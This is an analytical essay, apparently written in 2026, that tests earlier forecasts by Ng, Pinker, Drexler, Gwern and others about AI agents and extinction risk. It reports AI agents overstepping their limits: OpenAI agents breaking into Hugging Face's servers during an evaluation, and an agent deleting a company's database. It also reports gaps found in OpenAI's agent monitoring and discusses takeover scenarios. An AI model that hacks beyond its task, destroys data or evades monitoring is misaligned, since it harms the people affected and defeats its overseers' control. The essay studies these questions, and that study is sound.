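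A 2022 survey again gave 2060 as the date for high-level machine intelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which combined 1,714 researchers' answers from a survey one year later, gave 2047, along with a 10% chance by 2027. The forecast moved thirteen years in a single year, which shows how unsure the field was. All of these surveys are now out of date because they predate the agents that reinforcement learning made possible.

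They also put a date on something AI doesn't need in order to be dangerous. A machine can be much worse than people at many tasks and still do harm while pursuing a goal. By 2026 no AI could do every job better and more cheaply than a person, but agents could finish software tasks that take people many hours. In July, a little over eleven years after the Fusion interview, some of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of Ng's newsletter, traces the break-in to a test of hacking skill on which some agents had gotten stuck.

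Taken literally, Ng's forecast is *true but no answer to the worry*. He spoke of AI turning evil, and an agent can break into a server to get past an obstacle without being evil or sentient. But he also used the forecast as a reason not to work on the problem, and as a reason it has *failed*, because the problem arrived during his career. Whether AI could threaten humanity as a whole is *still untested*.

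### Ng takes up agents

Ng has been one of the most energetic promoters of agents since 2024. In March of that year, he wrote in his newsletter article *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1* that agent workflows would drive "massive AI progress this year". His team had compared published results on HumanEval, a set of coding problems. When the models wrote their answers in one pass, GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the problems and the newer GPT-4 solved 67.0%. GPT-3.5 reached as much as 95.1% inside an agent loop, a larger gain than the one from moving to GPT-4. Ng recommended having models check their own work, use tools such as web search, make plans, and divide tasks among several agents.

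That June, in a letter at the head of *Apple's Gen AI Strategy, Stability's Copyright-Clear Audio Generator, International Safety Agreements*, he explained why he preferred the adjective "agentic". People kept arguing over which systems were really agents, and the adjective allows for degrees. He considered prompting a model once clearly not agentic, and an autonomous system that takes high-level instructions, plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly agentic. His scale is close to what this report calls autonomy, except that it leaves out whether a person approves each step. The same issue approvingly noted that few of the government leaders at a recent meeting in Seoul appeared to take "science-fiction risks, such as AI takeover" seriously.

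This is consistent with his 2015 position, because he had never said that people wouldn't want such systems. But Huxiu's *吴恩达：编程Agent发展速度远超预期，正倒逼企业重构产品、团队和数据* (2026) reports that he told a developers' conference that coding agents had advanced faster than he expected. He still thinks artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, is decades away, according to QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). That is much sooner than his "hundreds of years" for evil AI, though he may not regard the two as the same thing.

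### One in ten million

Ng's view of extinction risk has hardly changed. At an August 2026 event in Las Vegas, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, brought up AIs that had escaped from test environments. Ng acknowledged the security risks but objected to the story that AI is "becoming a separate species that could take over the world" (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*). He accused leading laboratories of spreading fear to get laws against models that anyone can download. In September he told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and again blamed the industry's desire for publicity and favorable rules. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, found that the latest wave of warnings looked more like imitation than coordination. Even if a company profits from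 a warning, the warning can still be correct.

Ng's view has better support as a description of today's AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

Ng made his most careful argument in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (December 2023). He broke an AI takeover into steps and estimated the probability of each over a century. He gave less than one chance in 1,000 that a leading AI adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than one in 100 that other leading AIs fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and less than one in 100 that it gains the means to carry out that goal. Multiplying these gives less than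 one in ten million. He called the figures hypothetical and some of his assumptions debatable.

The scenario is closer to Omohundro's than the Mars remark was. In Ng's example, an AI asked to cut carbon emissions decides the best way is to get rid of people, which requires no malice. When Ng multiplies the probabilities of the steps, each must also be the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened, and an AI capable of the first step might be unusually good at the others.

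Events since then are most relevant to the second step. The agents that attacked Hugging Face assigned work to one another, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. They all belonged to one company, so they don't show how a rival's AI would behave, but they make one in 100 look too low. Raising that number to one in two still brings the total to only one in 200,000, mostly because of the other two numbers, for which Ng gave brief reasons and no data.

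## Pinker, 2015 to 2022: no economic motive, and no one so careless

Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist known for his books on language and on human progress. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, an essay for the website Edge, Pinker (2015) accepted that a machine could in principle duplicate and exceed the human mind. He didn't expect it in practice, because "we will probably never see the sustained technological and economic motivation" it would take. He argued that a machine can do a particular job without having all of a person's abilities. The inventors of the car didn't copy the horse, and a device that predicts epidemics doesn't need to be able to attract a mate.

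He made three more claims in the essay and kept them in his later writing. The first was that a machine's goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself", so an intelligent machine needn't want power, a desire he traced to human evolution. The second was that roboticists will add safeguards, using the same common sense that went into table saws and space heaters. The third was that they will have plenty of time to do so, because progress is slow and people will be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

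In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which he adapted for Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, Pinker wrote that as far as he knew there were "no projects to build an AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He thought such a project would be "commercially dubious" and the concept barely coherent. He wrote that one can always imagine a doomsday computer that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamperproof, but that the way to deal with it is simple: "Don't build one." He repeated that advice a year later in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter in the collection *Possible Minds*.

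### Who would pay for it

The remark about AGI projects was wrong when he made it. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had counted 45 of them, including DeepMind and OpenAI, in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017). Pinker names Baum's institute in the same excerpt, describing it as one of several that philanthropists pay to find new ways the world might end.

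His economic reasoning was better than his count. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Pinker asked why anyone would copy human intelligence when they could build the best possible translator, driver or dishwasher-emptier, and who would care whether the best driver was also a good babysitter.

Even a company that only wants to sell gadgets has a reason to build a general model first, because doing so can cost less than building each product separately. Suppose a company wants software for 1,000 different office jobs. At $5 million each, separate programs would cost $5 billion. If one general model costs $1 billion to train and $1 million to adapt to each job, the total is $2 billion. These numbers are invented, but the general model costs less whenever adapting it is much cheaper than starting again. Language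 models made adapting cheap. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Alexander (2026) points out that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without special training in any of these.

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of stock on November 19, 2026, and its closing price that day valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). "Commercially dubious" may yet prove a fair description of the profits. But Pinker's forecast was about motivation, and investors have been strongly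 motivated to put money into AI, even into companies that lose it.

OpenAI also announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built what it calls an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A machine that ran a research program would be very different from one that emptied a dishwasher, because a research program has no obvious end.

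The sentence before Pinker's forecast is about exceeding the powers of the human mind. As a forecast that people would lack the motivation to attempt that, it has *failed*. A defender could say that Pinker only meant a copy of a human being, appetites included. Nobody is building that, but a machine doesn't need human appetites to pursue a goal, so on this reading the forecast is *true but no answer to the worry*.

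### Two premises

Pinker's best-known argument is that the stories of accidental disaster refute themselves. In these stories people give a machine a goal and it pursues that goal literally, with no regard for anything else. Bostrom's paper clip machine is one example, and another is a machine that floods a town because its only instruction is to hold the water behind a dam at a certain level. In the *Possible Minds* chapter, Pinker argued that such stories depend on two premises:

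1. The designers are gifted enough to create an all-knowing, all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it.
2. The machine is clever enough to rewire brains and turn one element into another, yet so dim that it causes havoc by misunderstanding a simple request.

The stories depend on both premises, so Pinker's objection succeeds if either is absurd. Both sound absurd, mostly because of the words "all-powerful", "universe" and "dim", but the worry requires only weaker premises. Designers might build a powerful system that they only partly understand and give it more access than they should, and the system might understand its instructions without pursuing their purpose.

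The designers are many people at rival companies, but the premise treats them as one person who would have to be a genius and an idiot at once. If ten companies can build a dangerous system and each has an independent 95% chance of being careful, the chance that all ten are careful is about 60% (0.95^10). Competition probably lowers that chance, because a company that tests for six months may lose customers to one that tests for six weeks. Even sensible companies therefore have a reason to test less than they would like.

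Pinker also supplied the best evidence that designers may only partly understand what they build. In the Popular Science excerpt, he complained that recent advances had come from faster chips and bigger data rather than a better understanding of how intelligence works. If he is right, a company can train a very capable machine without knowing how it works, and there is no contradiction in its designers being both gifted and ignorant.

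The second premise has held up better, and the strongest support for Pinker's 2018 argument came from language models, a technology whose prospects he had doubted. He had written that only in a television comedy does a robot told to "kill the light" pull out a pistol. Today's language models rarely make that sort of mistake, and they are good at working out what somebody meant by a badly worded request. But in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, Pinker wrote that GPT-3 wasn't set up to take in or express intentions at all, and that this was why nobody used it to answer email or draft legal briefs.

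It supports only half of what he needs, though. A good tax adviser knows exactly what the legislature wanted a law to achieve and uses that knowledge to get around it. Pinker's own principle is that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so a system can know what people want without wanting them to have it. He wrote that choosing an action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", but a system can weigh only the goals it has, and intelligence can't add a concern for drowned townspeople if the system lacks one.

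In practice, training on people's judgments usually does make a language model act on what the user meant, so the machine in the second premise is unlikely to be a problem in ordinary conversation. But this behavior comes from training, which can go wrong or cover too few situations. It doesn't follow from the definition of intelligence, so the stories may be improbable but aren't self-refuting.

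### Pinker and Russell, 2020

Stuart Russell, who had answered both Etzioni and Ng, debated Pinker in June 2020. The Future of Life Institute published the transcript as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020). Pinker argued that stories of accidental disaster assume a machine with a single goal, and that no real machine has only one.

Pinker pointed out that car designers don't only try to make a car go as fast as possible. They also give it brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Russell answered that Pinker was avoiding the problem by calling a machine intelligent only if it behaves as people would wish, without saying how to build such a machine. Russell also called the number of goals a red herring, because once designers decide how to trade goals off against each other, any list of them amounts to a single ranking of possible futures. Anything missing from the list has no effect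 on that ranking.

Suppose the program running the dam scores each plan on how steady it keeps the water level, how much electricity it sells and how little it wears the gates. Opening the gates slowly scores 94, and opening them all at once scores 95. The program opens them all at once, because neither score accounts for the town downstream. Adding a fourth goal, such as protecting the fish, might happen to change the result, but it would still leave out the town. An engineer would remember the town, but Russell's example of something people would forget was the color of the sky, which is on nobody's list of human values because nobody has been able to change it. He said a powerful optimizer will tend to push the things its designers forgot to extreme values whenever this helps with the things they remembered.

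The catalytic converter in this example wasn't part of the car's original design. American carmakers made it standard in 1975, after Congress passed a clean air law and almost seventy years after the Model T. This fits Russell's point, since the first designers didn't include clean air among their goals. It also fits Pinker's, since people noticed the harm and fixed it, though they had decades to do so and the cars couldn't resist being changed.

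Russell also doubted that testing could settle the matter. Intel had run billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed an arithmetic fault. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a million clean tests, the rate could still be three in a million, which would mean several failures a day for agents that do millions of tasks daily. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is hard to ensure when a machine can do things nobody has thought of.

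Russell recalled telling Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, that Facebook had deployed a powerful system with the wrong goal by optimizing for clicks. LeCun answered that the company had stopped using clicks years earlier. When Russell asked why, LeCun said clicks were the wrong objective.

Pinker had good replies. He observed that the things that make failures hard to foresee, such as unpredictable people and slow experiments, also make it hard for a machine to become superintelligent. Russell agreed that some of the powers people imagine for such a machine are physically impossible. He didn't find it particularly plausible that AI would destroy humanity, because he expected early warnings, followed by strict limits if nobody could solve the problem.

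That brought their forecasts close together, but they differed over what would make them come true. Russell thought engineers avoid disasters by talking about them in advance, while Pinker thought such talk took attention away from climate change and pandemics, which needed it more. Still, Pinker allowed that "perhaps I have overestimated the common sense of the AI community". If researchers do need warning, his prediction that nobody will be so careless depends partly on warnings he considered a waste of effort.

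### Better and better gadgets

In the 2022 exchange, Pinker predicted that there would be no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets". He argued that every machine is good at some problems and bad at others, so intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of.

Aaronson offered a counterexample that needs no definition of intelligence. A computer that simulated Einstein's brain a thousand times faster than the original, given the physics of 1904, would discover special relativity within hours. If it were joined by sped-up copies of other great minds, and they could all talk to each other, the original humans would soon have little intellectual work left to do.

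Pinker answered that speed helps less than it seems to. If each new element in a theory doubles the number of possible theories, a computer that searches a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more elements, because ten doublings multiply the total by 1,024. He added that a faster computer doesn't speed up telescope observations or clinical trials. This is a good point, and such delays would slow down any machine that has to learn about the physical world. But the argument about search doesn't quite answer Aaronson, who had imagined speeding up a machine that already had Einstein's talent for skipping bad theories.

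A month later Pinker compared "superintelligence" to "superpower", a word anyone can define although nobody expects to meet Superman. Aaronson (2022), in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, replied that people regard airplanes and smartphones as mere tools only because people can still do so much that the devices can't. He asked whether a tool that did everything important better than its owner would still be just a tool. A company that makes a slightly better gadget each year never has to decide to build a superintelligence, so there may be no moment at which "Don't build one" applies.

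Pinker's short-term predictions from this period did badly. He doubited that larger models would stop making the silly mistakes that critics had found in GPT-3, such as failing to add one trophy to two. Alexander notes that GPT-4 could do the sum, and that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been a famous open question about fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker still doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially".

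Alexander wrote this in October 2026, after challenging Pinker to a public debate. He is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a superintelligent AI waits until people trust it and then kills nearly everyone in 2030. Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he conceded that the dangers of AI are real but stood by his view that most of the doomsday scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the paper clips. He wrote that debates reward showmanship and that people who want to bet should bet on verifiable predictions, but few of his own forecasts from 2015 to 2019 were ones anyone could have bet on.

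He returned to the subject at much greater length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), where he objects to Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review in Rand's voice, quotes Pinker's phrase for such numbers, "moods with decimal points". According to Robbins, both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. Pinker is reassured that AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply, whereas Alexander expects people to hand over control.

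In 2018, Pinker wrote that without human cooperation even an AGI bent on power would be "an impotent brain in a vat". Since then, many users have readily cooperated by giving agents access to their email, files and payment cards, because this makes the agents more useful. His argument is still strong for chip factories, which are much harder to hand over.

In 2018 Pinker supported his argument by writing that most AI experts weren't worried about these risks. That claim has weakened. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Those estimates alone don't show that the researchers were worried, but 72% also wanted safety research to get more priority.

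### Testing before release

In the *Possible Minds* chapter, Pinker supported his faith in engineers by pointing out that deaths in factories, homes and transport have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credited governments and engineers, who studied the accidents and changed the rules and designs. His 2015 essay had relied on common sense, but this explanation requires regulators and many accidents to study. Table saws fit the earlier explanation poorly, because around 2000 the big manufacturers turned down the inventor Steve Gass when he offered them a saw that stops its blade the moment it touches skin.

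AI companies in 2026 do a lot of testing, and they let outsiders watch more of it than they used to. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four outside groups. The groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

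In June a presidential order set up a voluntary arrangement under which US officials can examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The arrangement may be less voluntary than it sounds, because the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) gives the details.

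All this is roughly what Pinker said would happen. But a powerful agent can do damage before anyone releases it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during an evaluation. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two outside researchers then spent three weeks looking for gaps in the way OpenAI monitors its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and they found that nobody was monitoring the reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI has since started to monitor all such runs for its most capable models, which is the kind of feedback Pinker described, though it came after the accident.

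Some of the people closest to the work don't think it is careful enough. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Duncan, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, 2026). He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of not acting responsibly. Several safety researchers still at the two companies said publicly that they shared his fear (Merchant, *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

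Coxon's colleagues may be wrong about the danger. The psychologist Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, thinks nobody needs to worry about extinction by 2030 (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026), though he found Coxon a useful witness to what people inside the laboratories think. Their beliefs matter more to Pinker's forecast than whether they are right, because Pinker assumed that only an idiot would build a machine that might destroy everyone. Coxon describes intelligent people who believe they may be building such a machine and continue to do so.

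Pinker's safety claims therefore need separate verdicts. His prediction that engineers would add safeguards and test their machines is *borne out*. His prediction that people would keep hands-on control at every stage has *failed*, because agents now work for hours without anyone approving their steps. His claim that no one would give an untested machine control of the physical world is *still untested*.

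### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since made a better case for Pinker's general view than he did. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control. Their argument relies on how slowly organizations change, so it doesn't require engineers to be wise or depend on a particular definition of intelligence.

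They separate three stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and institutions adopt the products. Each stage has its own speed limit, and adoption is the slowest. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people, since hospitals and regulators want evidence before they trust anything new.

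This gives Narayanan and Kapoor a better answer to the paper clip story than calling it self-refuting. They argue that a machine will have to prove itself on less important tasks before anyone gives it authority over something important. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as fast as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paper clips, its owner will switch it off long before it runs a factory. They also distinguish capability from power. A very capable machine can still have little power if people limit what it can reach. They would therefore put more effort into controlling AI and making society resilient than into preventing superintelligence.

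Self-driving cars fit this account well. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on the robotaxi business the following year, while the more cautious Waymo expanded. The slow, patchy adoption of agents by consumers and businesses in 2026 also fits.

Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project objected in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people can adopt AI much faster than they adopted electric motors, because an employee with a browser doesn't have to wait for the employer to rebuild anything. Events since then give this some support, since neither the users who let OpenClaw into their accounts nor the company whose agent deleted its database waited for proof of reliability. The test that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would immediately catch a robot that steals paper clips, but it would miss the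 kind of agent Bostrom feared, which behaves well in small jobs because it is being watched.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and several AI 2027 authors agreed that AI will be a normal technology until something much more general and capable arrives, and that if this happened soon, it would not be normal. They also agreed that AI shouldn't control critical systems. This advice is much like Pinker's "Don't build one" and has the same weakness, that some people may not follow it.

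A technology's slow spread through society also offers little protection inside the company that makes it. A laboratory can put its agents to work on its next model without waiting for a hospital, a regulator or a customer to trust them. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that when it gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed about 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Because the agents still fail at more than half of these tasks, researchers have good reason to check their work closely, but they will have less reason as failures become rare.

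## Drexler, 2019: many limited services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler expected AI to take over much of AI research, and he thought this gave people less reason to build the kind of agent Bostrom feared. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. *Reframing Superintelligence* collects the Google Docs in which he shared his argument with AI safety researchers between December 2016 and November 2018. Pinker had asked who would pay for a general machine. Drexler assumed that people would pay for every ability a machine could offer, but asked what they would gain by combining them all in a single agent with its own goals.

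### A translator that knows everything

Drexler's alternative was a collection of services, which he called "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS). Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that does a particular task, with limits on what it produces, the resources it uses and how long it takes. The opposite is an agent that pursues open-ended goals for as long as it runs.

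Drexler's example is translation. A translation system takes in one text and returns another, and then its job is over. It would translate better if it knew more psychology, history and chemistry, perhaps more than any person has known. But that knowledge gives it no reason to change anything in the world, because it is scored only on the quality of the translation. Computing also costs money, so developers will reward economy as well as quality, which discourages the system from spending effort on anything else. Drexler used Bostrom's first thesis to argue against his second. If great intelligence can be combined with any goal, it can be combined with a small one, and not all small goals require survival and more resources.

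A translation service can't run a company, so Drexler proposed reaching general ability by combining narrow services, including some that coordinate the others and some that develop new ones. He reasoned that AI would let people automate more and more human tasks, including the tasks that make up AI research, so AI would speed up that research and each improvement would help with the next. He pointed to programs that were already searching for better neural network designs in 2017. He thought progress might become explosive, but that it would happen across a research process people can inspect rather than inside one machine rewriting itself.

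A hospital that wants software to schedule its operating rooms could use separate AI services to interpret the request, propose designs, build and test them, and monitor the result in use, with a manager picking the design. It could instead use one agent that did all four jobs and had a lasting goal of running the operating rooms well. By Drexler's reasoning, the hospital would then get much the same software, with fewer chances to check one part against another. One of his chapters is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value".

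He also treated learning as separate from performing tasks. A self-driving car that learned only from its own trips would learn slowly. A developer who pools millions of miles a day from a whole fleet learns much faster and can test an update before any car receives it, so the cars don't need to contain the system that improves them.

### What Drexler allowed

Drexler did not predict that no one would build agents. He counted agents that do particular tasks among the services. He wrote that strongly self-modifying agents would lose their usefulness "even as their implementation becomes more accessible", and he warned that advanced services could help somebody build a dangerous agent. He expected superintelligent services to come first, so that people would have powerful defenses by the time they faced a superintelligent agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes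 a later disclaimer in which he said of worries about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated". The post also fairly objects that anyone who can assemble a safe general system from tools can probably use the same methods to assemble an unsafe one.

Drexler presented his model partly as a description of where AI was going and partly as advice, which makes it harder to grade. A company that builds a reckless agent has ignored the advice but has not necessarily refuted the description. Still, several of his claims are definite enough to test. He held that developers would best achieve broad ability by combining specialized parts, and he thought research could speed up without an agent that rewrites itself. He also thought competition gave people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to machines, so senior decision makers would probably keep their authority.

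### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, reached a related view by considering how computing power was used. In the GPT-3.5 era, he argued that training a model to predict a fixed body of data was a hard-to-beat way to turn computation into intelligence. He called the resulting predictor an "intelligence forklift". He estimated that training the predictor had taken 99.9% of the computation, and a light adapter then turned it into a chatbot. Another light adapter could turn the same predictor into an agent.

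Barak agreed that people would build agents and find them useful, and he didn't insist on keeping a person in the loop. He said that most of the system's intelligence would come from a part that doesn't take actions.

That is still half right. Companies call this first stage pretraining and measure it by loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he says the later reinforcement learning stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Those skills are much of what customers pay for, so the second stage has become more than a light adapter.

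The share of computation wouldn't settle the safety question anyway, because a component that does little of the computing can still direct the rest of the system.

### Gwern's counter-forecast

Gwern had published the opposite forecast in a 2016 essay, before most of Drexler's documents existed, and has revised the essay since. The forecast is based partly on the economic claim that people want a job done rather than advice about it. Gwern's best evidence comes from "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human players, who no longer had to be grandmasters, mostly picked among moves the program suggested. Around 2007, the humans' mistakes began to decide games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

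The humans on these teams went from helping to hurting performance within about a decade. Chess games have clear results, so everyone could see when this happened, but a hospital that removed its managers too early might not find out for years. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, "but the pressure will always be there".

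Gwern also argues that a system able to act will become more intelligent, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a researcher wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses at which a drug works, and each test shows whether one dose works. If she tests the middle dose and keeps halving the remaining range, she needs ten tests, because 2^10 is 1,024. If someone else picks the doses at random, she still has about twenty candidates after a hundred tests. Similarly, an AI that can act may choose which examples to study, how long to work on a question, and when to look something up.

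Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when not to act. It also applies only to the best possible agent, which may be too expensive for anyone to train. Gwern concedes that reinforcement learning "is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but defends it as the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Barak could have accepted both claims. Companies did roughly what they imply, training their models first to predict and then to act.

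Drexler and Gwern both draw on research into automated searches for better network designs and training settings. Neither doubted that such a search worked, but Drexler regarded it as a research service, while Gwern regarded it as an agent taking actions inside the training process. Omohundro's argument depends on whether the system doing the search still has a goal once the search is over, and a program that returns a design and stops has no goal left.

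### The reviewer's share

Gwern's economic argument has some arithmetic behind it, known as Amdahl's law. Let *h* be the share of a job's time that goes to human review, and let automation make everything else *k* times faster. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*, so the speedup is

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

As *k* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches its upper limit of 1/*h*. In Gwern's example, a trading program's human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. With *h* = 0.5, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading.

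| Human share of the time | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.90 | 16.81 | 20 |

The pressure to remove the reviewer also grows as the machine improves. In the first row, once the rest of the work is ten times faster, review takes 91% of the total time. More agents don't help, because each job still needs the same amount of a person's attention. Hiring more reviewers lets a firm get through more jobs, but it doesn't make any single decision faster, which is what matters in trading.

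Drexler answered that people can guide and monitor research without taking part in it. He argued that speed matters most for tactical decisions, such as making a trade or steering a car, while quality matters more for strategic ones. A machine able to make an excellent strategic decision could instead give people excellent options to choose from. If choosing takes 1% of the time a project used to take, the project can go at most a hundred times faster, which would satisfy most companies.

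So the two forecasts agree on the law and differ only on the size of *h*. Drexler's small value is realistic if a person can quickly judge what the machine proposes. If she can't, she has to either slow everything down or approve proposals she doesn't understand, which would make her authority a formality.

### Shah's reasons on both sides

In 2019 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, examined why people might build goal-directed systems. He treated this question as separate from the dispute over tools and agents, because he thought a system could act without having a goal in the worrying sense. For example, a system that imitates a person would act much as she does. If it became more capable, it would imitate her better, but it wouldn't necessarily get better at achieving what she wants.

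The simplest reason to build goal-directed AI is that people want help with their goals. Shah replied that only the person and the machine together have to pursue the goal. The person could decide each morning what the machine should do, and the machine could plan only as far as that evening. He didn't claim that this was safe, since a very powerful system might do a lot of damage in a day. He also granted that if the machine were much more intelligent than the person, she would probably do best to delegate nearly everything to it.

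A second reason is that an AI pursuing a goal can find solutions no person would have thought of, as AlphaGo did with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol. Shah thought this was a good argument, but that the danger made it worth looking for alternatives. A system might reason the way people do but for much longer than any person could, or it might remain unsure of its goal and ask people when the possible goals call for different actions.

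His third reason was that reinforcement learning looked like the most promising way to exceed human performance, and in its mathematics a system seeks the largest total reward over all future time. In practice, though, developers train in episodes, and only rewards earned within an episode count toward its score. One example in the discussion under Shah's post was a system that spends the whole episode making money to use later. It would earn no reward, so training would select against it. A commenter wasn't fully reassured, because a system that had learned to value something useful within an episode might go on valuing it afterward.

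Much of the work people give to agents in 2026 resembles Shah's morning instructions, though the "day" is now longer and less regular. But training in episodes doesn't rule out open-ended goals, and it gives little protection from an agent that does something harmful before its episode ends.

### A tool world and an agent world

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND Corporation report, tries to estimate how much economic growth would be lost by keeping AI as a tool. It compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work better. In "Agent World", AI can replace workers and researchers entirely, and owners can copy it as needed. Sytsma ran a growth model many times, each time with new random values for the uncertain quantities. Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and 2.6 points faster in the median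 run.

A steady growth advantage of 2.6 percentage points a year would make Agent World's economy about two-thirds larger after twenty years. Sytsma puts the average ratio in 2045 much higher, at three to nearly four, because Agent World's growth explodes in a minority of runs. In some runs it becomes several orders of magnitude richer.

Sytsma acknowledges that the result follows largely from how he set up the comparison. Only Agent World can grow its supply of researchers faster than its population. The comparison also assumes that Agent World's AI is safe and successfully deployed, with no serious transition costs, so the estimate is an upper bound. Tool World still came out ahead in about 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

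This supports Gwern's view that a ban on agents would be expensive and therefore hard to keep. It is weaker evidence about Drexler's view, because most of his services would belong in Agent World. They automate research too, and many of them would work without a person at each step. In the RAND model the extra growth comes from no longer needing a person for each job, and that doesn't require giving any machine an open-ended goal.

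### Agent teams at OpenAI

OpenAI's research department is now a good place to test both forecasts because its staff have the best agents and plenty of computing power, though it is also a biased one because the company sells agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's November figures. In October, over two-thirds of the researchers had at least four agents working at once at the busiest moment of an average day. Agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who did nothing but watch her agents all day would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of their work, so she can't be approving every step.

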